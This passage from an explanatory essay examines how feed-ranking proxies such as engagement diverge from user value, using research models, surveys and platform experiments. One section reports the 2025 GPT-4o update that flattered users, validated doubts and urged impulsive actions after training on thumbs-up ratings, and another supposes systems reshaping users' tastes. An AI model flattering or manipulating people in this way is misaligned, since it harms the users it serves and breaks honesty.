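The two must also add up to 3, so the video's expected value is 1.5, and the other half of its score is, on average, luck. For normal distributions with other variances, the expected value is the score multiplied by var(V) ÷ (var(V) + var(N)). If the noise had a variance of 4, a score of 3 would mean an expected value of 0.6.

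The figure of 1.5 depends on the shapes of the distributions as well as their means and variances. If every video were worth either 1 or −1, with equal chances, and the noise stayed normal, a video that scored 3 would almost certainly be worth 1, so its expected value would be about 1.

This mechanism does less harm than the other three. Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out that the highest-scoring option is still the best choice. Under the normal distributions assumed above, the top scorer among 1,000 candidates has an average score of about 4.6 and an average value of about 2.3. The most valuable candidate would average about 3.2 and a random one 0, so the system still gets most of the available benefit. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends correcting for the error with Bayes' rule, which here means shrinking each score towards the average, and shrinking noisier scores more.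 This changes the order of a feed only when some scores are noisier than others, as when a new video with forty views competes with one that has a million.

The result can be much worse if the gap between proxy and goal is occasionally enormous. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on how likely very large gaps are. They call Goodhart's law "weak" when pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, and "strong" when it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) restates the distinction without assuming that the goal and the gap are independent. Feeds can produce very large values. Some Facebook posts had scores that reached a billion, and it seems unlikely that they were millions of times more meaningful than the average post.

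### Extremes, false causes and gaming

A proxy can also track its goal well over the ordinary range and fail beyond it, a problem called extremal Goodhart. Someone who watches for an hour in the evening has probably enjoyed it more than someone who leaves after five minutes. But a system that searches for the longest possible sessions will find people who fell asleep with autoplay on. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a geometric version, in which two quantities rise together but no point can lie outside a large circle. Picking the point with the highest first quantity improves both when there are only a few points to choose from, but with an immense number it leads to the edge of the circle, where the first quantity is at its maximum and the second is zero.

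According to *Embedded Agency*, this kind of failure often comes with little or no warning because the proxy works until the system leaves the familiar range. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests choosing options with a high score, but not so high that they differ drastically from anything seen when the proxy was checked.

Causal Goodhart happens when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Suppose newcomers who follow thirty accounts in their first week usually stay with an app, because keen people do both. If the designers make the app follow thirty accounts for everyone, the count goes up, but nobody becomes keener. The mistake requires an intervention, so a ranking system that only picks among existing videos largely avoids it. Teams that design buttons, prompts and notifications are more likely to make it.

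The last mechanism, adversarial Goodhart, involves people with their own goals. Once a platform rewards a measure, creators can raise it without supplying what it stood for, as YouTube's reply girls did with clicks. Manheim and Garrabrant connect some cases to the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. Better predictions offer little protection against this, because a model can correctly predict that viewers will click on a misleading thumbnail.

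*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful, and that Goodhart's original law doesn't seem to be about selection on noise. Both points have some merit. A creator who begs for likes and a political party that changes its policies to suit an algorithm both count as adversaries, though a platform could penalize the begging much more easily. Noise makes the top-ranked items do worse on the outcome than their proxy scores suggest, but the proxy and the outcome remain related.

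### What the objective leaves out

A proxy can also fail because it measures only some of what the owner cares about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an owner who values several features of the world but gives the system an objective that includes only some of them. The owner wants more of every feature, but the features compete for limited resources.

One of their examples is a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Total value is A + B + C + D. Users' attention and the space on the screen are limited, which the model represents by requiring that

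A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100.

The designers put only A and B in the objective, because C and D are harder to measure.

Suppose the feed starts with A and B at 1 and C and D at 7, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards A and B, the total rises to a peak of 20, when all four features are at 5. But the system's score, A + B, is 10 at that point and can still rise, so the system keeps shifting resources until A and B are each about 7.1 and C and D are 0. The score and the total are then both about 14.1, which leaves the total lower than at the start. An owner who looked only at the score would have seen steady improvement.

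The general theorem gives a worse result. If the omitted features can fall far enough, optimizing any fixed and incomplete objective eventually pushes total value below any given level, whatever optimization algorithm is used. The main assumption is, loosely, that going far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or bad. That holds, for example, when each further increase in a feature brings less benefit for the resources it uses.

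Real feeds only partly fit these assumptions. The theorem assumes that the system optimizes one objective forever, but companies change their weights and retrain their models. It also assumes that features compete, which they don't always do. For example, total watch time went up when YouTube demoted sensational tabloid videos.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The system could hold every feature the objective leaves out at its current level, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. Or people could regularly update the objective to name the features that matter most at the time. The second remedy works if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Both are hard to carry out. A system can't easily protect diversity or well-being without measuring them, and the designers left them out because they were hard to measure. Updates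 depend on someone noticing the damage and having the authority to act. Facebook, for example, took about three years to stop rewarding angry reactions.

### Choices that people regret

A company that only wants happy users can still go wrong if it assumes that what they do is what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

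In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the reflective side's preferences count as the real ones. After each item in a feed, there is a chance p that the impulsive side simply goes on to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". If the impulse doesn't strike, the reflective side decides whether to stay. It still wants more with probability q after each item. An item it wants is worth v on average, and the time spent on any item could have brought W elsewhere. Then

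expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each line covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers the overrun, when the user keeps scrolling and only loses time. If the expected benefit is negative, the reflective side doesn't open the app.

Take v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and let the platform make its content more and more moreish.

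| Moreishness (p) | Session length, in items | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Engineers who saw only session lengths would record two successes in a row and then lose the user. Kleinberg and colleagues use this pattern to explain why some of the heaviest users quit "cold turkey". Sessions reach their maximum of ten items when p is 5/6, where the user's benefit is zero. A feed with no moreishness and q = 0.9 would also hold the user for ten items but give a benefit of 10, so engineers couldn't distinguish the two feeds by session length alone.

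The model assumes that the reflective side is always right about what is good for the person, which is disputable. Some people who resolve to watch only lectures may be better off with the comedy they choose. The model also assumes that users can accurately predict how much they will benefit from a visit. People who underestimate their own impulses would keep coming back after the visits had begun to leave them worse off, and the platform wouldn't get the warning that a sudden departure provides.

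Recommending whatever the user's reflective side values most can also fail, as Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) explain in *Recommendation and Temptation*. One of them once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as their first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. In their model, every item has some "enrichment", its real value to the user, and some "temptation", its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest weighted mix of the two, and can always choose something outside the platform.

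Suppose a user picks whichever activity scores highest, giving enrichment a weight of 0.4 and temptation 0.6. A serious documentary with an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 2 scores 4.8. Scrolling through another app, with an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 8, scores 5.2. If the platform recommends the documentary, the user scrolls instead and gets an enrichment of 1. The user would watch a good drama with 6 on both counts, because it scores 6. But if the alternative were revising for an exam, with an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 3, it would score only 5.4. The user would still choose the drama, and would get more enrichment if the platform recommended nothing.

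Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to recommend, in each round, the item that most increases the expected enrichment of what the user actually chooses. The proof assumes that the platform knows each item's enrichment and temptation, and how likely each outside option is. Using estimates of these values, their method beat simpler ones in simulations and on MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings. The model suits YouTube and Netflix, where people choose what to watch, better than feeds where seeing a post is almost the same as consuming it.

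### How to choose the weights

Most platforms combine several imperfect signals, so the practical question is how much each should count. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, consider three properties of a behaviour such as a click or a like. It is value-faithful if people do it more often with items they value on reflection. It is strategy-robust if producers find it hard to manipulate. And it is noisy if a model trained on limited data predicts it unreliably. In their model, two producers compete for the top place in one user's feed, and the weights that most often put the better item first follow a simple rule:

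weight ∝ value-faithfulness ÷ variance of the prediction.

Suppose the predicted chance of a like is 0.3 higher for the better of two videos, and the predicted chance of a share is 0.4 higher. But shares are rarer, and their predictions have four times the variance. If the variance for likes is 1, dividing each difference by its variance gives weights of 0.3 for likes and 0.1 for shares. A like should therefore count three times as much as a share, even though a share is better evidence of value. So even an owner who cares only about what users value has reason to weight cruder signals heavily, if those are the ones the models can predict.

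In this model, manipulation doesn't change which weights are best for users. Manipulation is equally hard for both producers, so they put in the same effort and their ranking stays the same. Only the producers lose, because their effort gains them nothing. The best weights for producers therefore favour behaviours that are hard to fake.

That result depends on treating the value of each item as fixed. Milli and colleagues say it would no longer hold if producers' effort improved the content. Presumably it would also fail if the effort made the content worse, as BuzzFeed's chief executive said was happening at his company. An owner who followed the formula and ignored manipulation would be taking a considerable risk.

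Milli and colleagues tested the formula on a dataset of about 70 million URLs shared on Facebook. They ranked links from 2017 that had at least 100,000 views in a month, using the six reactions then available. A "love" counted as one unit of value, and every other reaction counted according to how closely it correlated with "love". They estimated the weights from one month's data and used them to rank the next month's links. The formula gave the most weight to "love" and "wow". They compared its weights with weights based on faithfulness alone and with Facebook's own, which gave every emoji five times the weight of a like.

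The formula's weights produced more user value than Facebook's weights or weights based on faithfulness alone. The top links also included less misinformation, as judged by Facebook's outside fact-checkers, and came from higher-quality sites. The advantage over Facebook's weights is partly a result of the test's definition of value, which was based on "love" and which Facebook had not used. The advantage over the weights based on faithfulness alone is more informative, because both sets were designed for the same definition. The drop in misinformation is encouraging because the formula doesn't take misinformation into account. But the test reordered old links and gave everyone the same ranking, and publishers had no chance to respond to the new weights.

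### Changing the tastes that the system measures

These models of feeds treat people's tastes as fixed, but a feed might change them. Someone who watches angry commentators every night for a year may come to want more of them. The system's predictions would then be right, and its measurements would fit that person's wishes better than before because the wishes had changed, so checks on accuracy wouldn't reveal a problem.

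Longer-term objectives give a system more opportunity to change what people like. A model trained only to predict the next click isn't rewarded for influencing what a person will like next month. A system that learns by trial and reward to keep people coming back could do better by making them easier to please, even if nobody at the company intended it. Companies usually regard retention as a better goal than clicks, but it carries more of this risk.

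It is plausible that a feed changes its users' tastes, but the evidence is weak. Kleinberg and colleagues note that economists' models of addictive substances include a similar effect, in which past consumption changes how much a person benefits later, but they leave it out of their own model. Platform logs can't show whether tastes have changed. If a feed gradually fills with angry commentators, the user may have changed, or the system may have become better at predicting what the user already liked. A convincing test would randomly assign people different feeds for many months, then offer everyone the same choices somewhere else. In the 2020 experiment on Facebook reshares, researchers detected no change in beliefs, which is evidence against a large, fast effect on political views but doesn't rule out slower changes in taste.

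### The flattering version of GPT-4o

Chatbots have had the same problem with proxies. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version aimed to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

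OpenAI traced the problem partly to an additional reward signal in training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said the signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. As in a feed's value model, each signal's influence depends on its weight relative to the others, so adding a new one can unintentionally weaken an old one. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

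The launch decision had a similar weakness. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had said that the model seemed slightly "off", but the company went ahead because users responded well in A/B tests. People who give flattery a thumbs-up will probably also like it in an A/B test. The training signal and the test therefore had the same flaw, so their agreement was poor evidence that the model had improved. The testers, who judged the model in a different way, were right to be uneasy.

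OpenAI's explanation is self-reported and doesn't isolate how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. If it is broadly correct, training on people's immediate approval was enough to make the proxy drift from the outcome, without anyone gaming the signal.

### When a proxy holds up

Some proxies work well for years, and Kleinberg and colleagues prove one set of conditions under which engagement would. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value, a feed that maximizes session length gives users almost as much benefit as possible. Let α be the highest moreishness of any available content, and let every kind of content have an average value within β of some figure v₀. The user then loses at most

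2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α),

where T is the expected session length in the feed that would be best for them. With v₀ = 2, T = 5 and both α and β at 0.05, the loss is at most about 0.6, out of a possible benefit of roughly 5. If α rises to 0.5, the limit rises to about 2.6, and the guarantee is no longer worth much. A recipe app might meet these conditions. A platform that carries everything from lectures to prank clips almost certainly doesn't.

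A proxy is also safer when the owner has tested it on changes like the one under consideration. Netflix's 123 past experiments are good evidence for its new proxy as long as the company keeps making similar adjustments, but much weaker evidence that the proxy would work for a completely different kind of feed.

Gaming is less of a problem when outsiders can't benefit from the measure, or when faking a good result is harder than producing the real outcome. *Goodhart Taxonomy* also suggests keeping the measure secret, which conflicts with the disclosure regulators in Europe and China now demand. Secrecy may not last anyway, since publishers and political parties worked out what Facebook was rewarding by watching which of their posts spread.

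The same post recommends a second proxy whose errors are independent of the first one's. The system optimizes one, and the owner uses the other only to check the result. Netflix engineers did nearly the opposite when they treated a gain in retention as suspect unless viewing had risen too. The second proxy works as a check only as long as no team has a target for raising it.

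## Can a platform measure what users value and rank by that?

A platform can ask people what they think of a video, as YouTube does, but very few answer. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese video app Kuaishou shows a satisfaction question on about 0.5% of video views, and that users answer fewer than 2% of those questions. That is at most one answer for every 10,000 views. To rank by what users value, engineers have to turn those few answers into a score for every user and every video.

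### From a few answers to everyone's feed

Engineers usually pick at random which views to ask users about. Likes and comments come mostly from a small share of users, and a random sample avoids that bias. But the rule for when to ask can bring back some bias. Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so the answers leave out videos that people abandon at once.

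People also choose whether to answer. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe how TikTok corrects for the resulting bias. A model predicts each user's chance of answering, and TikTok weights each answer by the inverse of that chance. Suppose an app asks 1,000 keen users and 1,000 casual ones. If 100 keen users answer, 80 of them favourably, and 20 casual users answer, 10 of them favourably, the raw total is 90 favourable answers out of 120, or 75%. Counting each keen answer ten times and each casual answer fifty times gives 1,300 out of 2,000, or 65%. That figure is right if the people who answered resemble the rest of their group.

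As at YouTube, another model then learns from these answers to predict everyone else's. At TikTok, the predictions enter the value model as extra terms:

final score = w₁ × p(answer 1) + w₂ × p(answer 2) + … + the score from likes, follows and other reactions.

Many of TikTok's questions are about bad experiences, such as seeing videos that users find sexual or inappropriate, so the weights on those answers are presumably negative. A platform could survey its users every day and still give their answers almost no influence by setting these weights close to zero.

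The predictions are also weak. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. At that correlation, a video predicted to rate one standard deviation above average will actually rate about a fifth of a standard deviation above it. Some of the gap may be noise in the answers, since Yu and colleagues acknowledge that users may respond at random. As with clicks, predictions that are weak for any one viewer can still improve a feed across millions of viewers.

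Kuaishou's engineers also found that survey answers had little influence on training because there was so much more behavioural data. They gave the answers a separate set of parameters that data on clicks and watch time couldn't overwrite, and used these to shift the main ranking slightly towards videos that users had called satisfying. In a seven-day test in two parts of the app, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, watch time by about half a percent in each, and the retention measure by 0.04%.

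### Meta's survey on Facebook Reels

In January 2026 Meta described a similar system for Reels, Facebook's short videos. Each day, in randomly selected viewing sessions, it asks users to rate from 1 to 5, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Engineers convert the answers to yes or no and use them to train a small model, the User True Interest Survey model. This model still relies partly on behaviour, because its inputs include the main ranking system's existing predictions. The survey answers show which patterns of predicted behaviour accompany real interest.

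Meta compared the model with its earlier rules for guessing people's interests. In the table, accuracy is the share of all guesses that were right. Precision is the share of predicted matches that users confirmed, and recall is the share of users' matches that the method found. The last two rows are calculated from Meta's percentages.

| | Earlier rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |
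| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Supposed matches per 1,000 videos | about 370 | about 410 |
| Correct matches per 1,000 videos | about 180 | about 260 |

Together, the percentages imply that users called about 39% of the videos a match. A rule that labelled every video a mismatch would have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than Meta's earlier rules. The survey model is clearly better, though it still misses a third of the videos people say match their interests. The comparison doesn't show how well watch time alone would have predicted interests, because the earlier rules were a separate attempt to guess them.

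In Meta's A/B test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta measured its own system, and its announcement doesn't give margins of error or the length of the test. Meta had trained the model to predict ratings, so the better ratings are the least surprising result. The fall in violations is more independent evidence, but it is small.

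The rise in engagement suggests that showing people what they say interests them didn't reduce activity on Reels. Kuaishou's test suggests something similar. But a company is more likely to launch and publicize a survey model that raises engagement than one that lowers it, so the published cases probably make serving users' stated interests look more compatible with engagement than it is.

### Which question should the platform ask?

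*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared Meta's interest question with two others. One asked whether a video was worth the user's time. The other, also called Retentive Relevance, asked how likely the user was to return to the platform for more posts like it. Users in 18 countries answered the questions between December 2024 and January 2025.

They judged the questions by how well the answers helped forecast whether someone would come back and watch videos the next day. The forecast already used 28 days of each person's history and their activity that day. AUC in the table is the chance that the forecast ranks a randomly chosen person who returned above one who didn't.

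| Answer added to the forecast | Number of answers | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 78.0% | 0.830 |
| Likely to return for more posts like this | 63,708 | 83.0% | 0.860 |
| Worth your time | 76,263 | 78.0% | 0.828 |
| Matches your interests | 58,872 | 78.2% | 0.838 |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. It helped most with people who had little history on the platform, raising the AUC from 0.63 to 0.70. Its answers correlated with the worth-your-time answers (0.63) and the interest answers (0.58), so the three questions overlap considerably but don't measure the same thing.

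The interest question failed this test, yet Meta says that ranking by it improved retention on Reels. Both results can be right, because one answer about one video may not help much in predicting whether a person will return, while a ranking change affects every video they see. An answer can also improve the forecast without revealing much about the video. Someone who opens the app every morning, for example, may say they are likely to return no matter what they have just watched. The 28 days of history should remove some of this effect but probably not all of it.

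Bakhshi and colleagues therefore also tested the question in the ranking itself. They trained a model to predict p, the chance of a "likely" or "very likely" answer, and adjusted each video's score:

- if p is above 0.76, the score rises by a fixed amount α
- if p is below 0.38, the score falls by β × (0.38 − p)
- otherwise the score stays the same.

After 14 days, sessions per user had risen by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026, so the gain in retention was barely distinguishable from zero. Likes rose by 0.169%, skips fell by 0.188%, and reported content fell by 1.36%. (These figures appear in the paper as both percentages and percentage points, and percentages seem more likely.) The fall in reports is good evidence that the feed became less unpleasant. The published results don't show whether more people found their time well spent.

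In the preprint, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) presented the question as a way to capture users' longer-term intentions. In the final version, which still has "Long-Term User Value" in its title, they limit the claim to users returning within days and concede that the results don't establish any longer-run value to users.

A company that prefers this question because it predicts whether users will return changes what the system learns from, but not the company's measure of success. Suppose the skills app from earlier adopts Meta's formula. Of the people who watch a lesson on fixing a tap, 90% would say it was worth their time, but only 20% would say they'll be back for more, because their tap now works. For a prank clip, the figures are 40% and 80%. If the model predicts these answers correctly, the formula raises the prank clip and lowers the lesson. The feed is then based on users'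 answers, but it is still the one a retention target would favour.

There is a fair case for Meta's choice, because deciding to come back the next day takes more thought than an idle click, and people tend to return to things they value. A platform that ignored return visits might also please its users so rarely that they forgot about it. This defence works better for entertainment than for anything people need only once. Meta's choice also means that a user's opinion counts only as far as it predicts use. TikTok's researchers also link opinion to use, reporting that the share of favourable survey answers correlates strongly with the number of daily users.

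### Inferring value without a survey

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) tried to use behaviour alone to infer what users value. They treated value as a yes-or-no variable that can't be observed directly, and looked for one behaviour, the "anchor", whose meaning they were willing to assume. On Twitter (now X), the anchor was clicking "See less often" on a notification about a tweet, which they assumed nobody does for a tweet they value.

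A simplified example shows how one trusted signal can give meaning to the others. Suppose that users value half of their notifications and click "See less often" on 1% of them. All those clicks fall on the unvalued half, so the rate there is 2%. If the only thing that affects these clicks is whether the user values the tweet, then for any other behaviour,

chance of value = 1 − (rate of "See less often" alongside that behaviour) ÷ 2%.

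If people click "See less often" on 0.1% of the notifications they retweet, the chance that they value a retweeted one is 1 − 0.1 ÷ 2, or 95%.

The formula fails for opening a notification, because people often open one to find out what it is before dismissing it. If people click "See less often" on 3% of the notifications they open, the formula gives a chance of value of minus 50%, which is impossible. The simplest version of the researchers' model failed in this way for most behaviours. They fixed it by comparing opened notifications with unvalued notifications that people also opened. If people click "See less often" on 10% of those unvalued notifications, the chance that they value a notification they open is 1 − 3 ÷ 10, or 70%.

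The corrected model, fitted to three days of data from millions of users, estimated the chance of value at 65% after a click in the notifications tab, 77% after watching a video, 84% after following a link and 93% after a reply. It also captured combined effects that a weighted sum would miss. After a long stay on Twitter, the chance of value was 91% if the notification had brought the person there, but 64% if they were already in the app.

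These numbers depend on strong assumptions. To estimate how people treat notifications they don't value, the researchers used notifications that Twitter had sent at random and assumed that none of them had any value. They also assumed that users valued half of the notifications an algorithm had chosen. They describe this step as a heuristic that needs care. Their main evidence that the measure works is that it put the behaviours in a sensible order. They didn't report engagement, because a measure meant to differ from engagement can't be judged by it, and they left comparisons with survey answers for later.

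The choice of anchor also determines what counts as value. Milli and colleagues rejected likes as an anchor because people use them to bookmark a tweet or politely end a conversation. "See less often" can also mislead. Someone who enjoys a furious argument has no reason to ask for fewer such tweets, so the method would treat their angry reply as a sign of value. Facebook's trouble with comments suggests this isn't rare.

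### Other signals besides engagement

Cunningham and colleagues reviewed a wider group of signals that includes anchors and surveys. Platforms also score items for quality, using paid raters or software, and give users controls such as blocking or hiding. Few people use these controls. Most platforms at the workshop put usage at no more than a few percent, not counting the follow button. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of people hid their like counts when they had to choose to, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

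Rare signals can be useful if a model predicts them for every user. When Facebook ranked posts partly by how likely a user was to dismiss them, such as by clicking the X in the corner, favourable answers to its "worth your time" question rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

The benefits of ranking by quality scores can take a long time to appear. Facebook stopped using some of these scores to rank the feeds of a random group of users. Over the first month, those users became more active, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. A company that judged the scores by a month-long test would have dropped them.

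Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already ranking by predicted survey answers. Several had found that at least one such prediction was correlated with long-term retention, though not every survey worked, and the reviewers knew of no clear public evidence of this. The later tests at Meta and Kuaishou provide some evidence, but the companies ran them and the effects on retention are tiny. Changing people's opinion of the platform as a whole or their general well-being is harder still. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its "meaningful social interactions" changes and found no difference in well-being between those who had the new ranking and those who had gone without it for six months.

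### What the answers can miss

Weighting is the usual way to correct for nonresponse, and it helps. Among the quarter of TikTok users least inclined to answer, it raised the AUC of the satisfaction predictions from 0.71 to 0.86. But that test, like YouTube's check on its surveys, could include only people who had answered, and weighting cannot show how the rest feel. Large weights also make the results unstable, because a respondent who had a one-in-a-thousand chance of answering counts as a thousand people. Bakhshi and colleagues trimmed the extreme weights, which makes the results steadier but restores some of the bias.

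Mood is harder to correct for. Meta and Kuaishou both ask users about a video during or just after it, which reduces errors of memory but means that people are often still in the state that kept them scrolling. Ordinary ups and downs should average out over thousands of answers, but the bias would remain for videos that people habitually watch late at night, when they are tired and easily pleased. Some platforms ask about the last visit at the start of the next one, when people have some distance from what they watched but may not remember individual videos.

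Some people may also answer as the person they would like to be. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms often got quite different results when they asked users whether a post angered them than when they asked whether it would anger other people. Researchers have long asked about other people to get past embarrassment, but users are then guessing instead of reporting their own experience. When someone says they want fewer prank clips and then watches ten, the owner still has to decide whether to rely on the survey or the viewing log.

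The answer scale also matters. Participants said it was hard to get ratings other than 4 or 5 out of 5, partly because "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, on a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

All of these questions concern the person watching, who can be delighted with a video that humiliates a classmate or spreads a false rumour about a neighbour. Facebook tried to cover such cases by asking users whether a post was "good for the world". In a 2020 analysis, the posts with the widest reach were less likely than average to be called good for the world and more likely to be called bad for it, so the question measured something that popularity did not. But users often can't know whom a post affects, and their answers will partly reflect their politics. Former employees have said that Facebook chose the question because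 it correlated with the company's other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change.

Facebook has also tried to measure effects on other people by experiment. Lada, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling*, showed the posts of a random 2% of creators to more of their followers. These creators received 26% more likes and 9% more comments than a comparison group, and posted 0.19% more. The researchers then trained a model to find the creators who respond most to attention, so that the feed could favour them and everyone else would have more to see. This approach measures effects beyond the single viewer, but it counts other people only as an audience and measures their benefit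 in posts, likes and comments, so the score still leaves out the humiliated classmate.

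## How much does changing the objective change what people see and think?

Companies that run feeds did most of the tests described so far, and they decide what to measure and publish. Academic researchers have also tested ranking rules on real users by giving some people a reordered feed and comparing them with people who kept the usual one.

Many of these experiments compare a platform's ranking with reverse-chronological order, which shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. These comparisons measure the effect of the whole ranking system, including any posts it adds from accounts the user doesn't follow. They don't quite test a change of objective, because a chronological feed doesn't predict or maximize anything. A few studies come closer by re-ordering posts according to what users said they wanted, how hostile the posts were, or the personal values they expressed.

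### What appears in the feed

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) audited Twitter in February 2023, shortly before it became X. For each of 806 American users, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the researchers added the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated both sets of tweets, mixed in random order.

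| Rating | Engagement ranking compared with chronological order, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

A standard deviation is the typical spread of ratings in the chronological feed. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a rise of 0.24 standard deviations would put the average tweet level with a chronological tweet at the 59th percentile, and a rise of 0.75 would put it at the 77th. Twitter's ranking picked political tweets that users wanted less than the ones they would have seen in the chronological feed.

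Milli and colleagues then simulated another feed using the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the twenty or so they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, and its tweets made readers happier. But it was calmer mostly because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. A Democrat would have seen fewer tweets from Republicans and fewer insults aimed at Democrats, but about as many insults aimed at Republicans. Readers did not feel significantly better about their opponents than they did with the engagement feed.

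This drawback may be fixable. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one, hostility fell sharply without a rise in tweets from the reader's own side. A real platform could also choose from a much larger pool than the study's, in which about half of the tweets had already been selected by Twitter's ranking.

The largest experiment with a chronological feed took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to switch some consenting users to chronological order for three months. The study covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton SPIA, 2023). According to the researchers' own summary, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research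 Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023), chronological order increased political content on Facebook by 15.2%, reduced uncivil posts by 43%, and increased content from untrustworthy sources by 68.8%, from about 2.6% of the feed to 4.4%.

Other researchers dispute what that last figure means. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Facebook made emergency changes to its ranking around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. These changes reduced misinformation in the group that kept the normal feed. According to University College Dublin, where one of the critics works, Facebook made 63 changes from early November, and views of misinformation fell by at least 24%.

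Suppose the fall was exactly 24%, applied to untrustworthy sources throughout the experiment, and affected only the normal feed. Without the changes, that feed would have contained about 1.32 times as much untrustworthy content (1 ÷ 0.76). The chronological feed would then have had only about 28% more than the normal one, instead of 69% more. This is a rough illustration, because the changes covered only part of the experiment, but it suggests that Facebook's usual ranking kept out less untrustworthy content than the study seemed to show. The feed has changed again since then. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, according to University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026).

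The dispute also provides evidence for the effect test, because Facebook reduced the misinformation people saw by changing how it ranked posts.

X's ranking algorithm increased political content, whereas Facebook's had reduced it. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Several hundred of them ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. Political posts made up 50.2% of the algorithmic feed and 46.5% of the chronological one. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed showed about 20% more conservative posts, about 3% more liberal posts, 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organizations.

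The tilt toward conservative posts doesn't show that anyone at X intended it. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, under different owners.

Discarding engagement altogether changes a feed's order almost completely. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model label posts from people's own X feeds for 19 basic human values, such as achievement and caring. Each value got a weight, either based on a questionnaire or set by the user. The weighted labels determined each post's score, as in a value model, but with human values in place of predicted reactions.

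Jahanbakhsh and colleagues reordered 188 X feeds to follow users' values. On average, the new order and X's order agreed on 53% of pairs of posts and disagreed on 47%, which is barely more agreement than random shuffling would produce. The difference between those shares, known as Kendall's tau, was 0.06. In blind comparisons with 141 and 250 people, users could generally tell which feed followed their values, though this became harder when they adjusted several values at once. The researchers did not test whether people would spend as long on such a feed or think differently after reading it.

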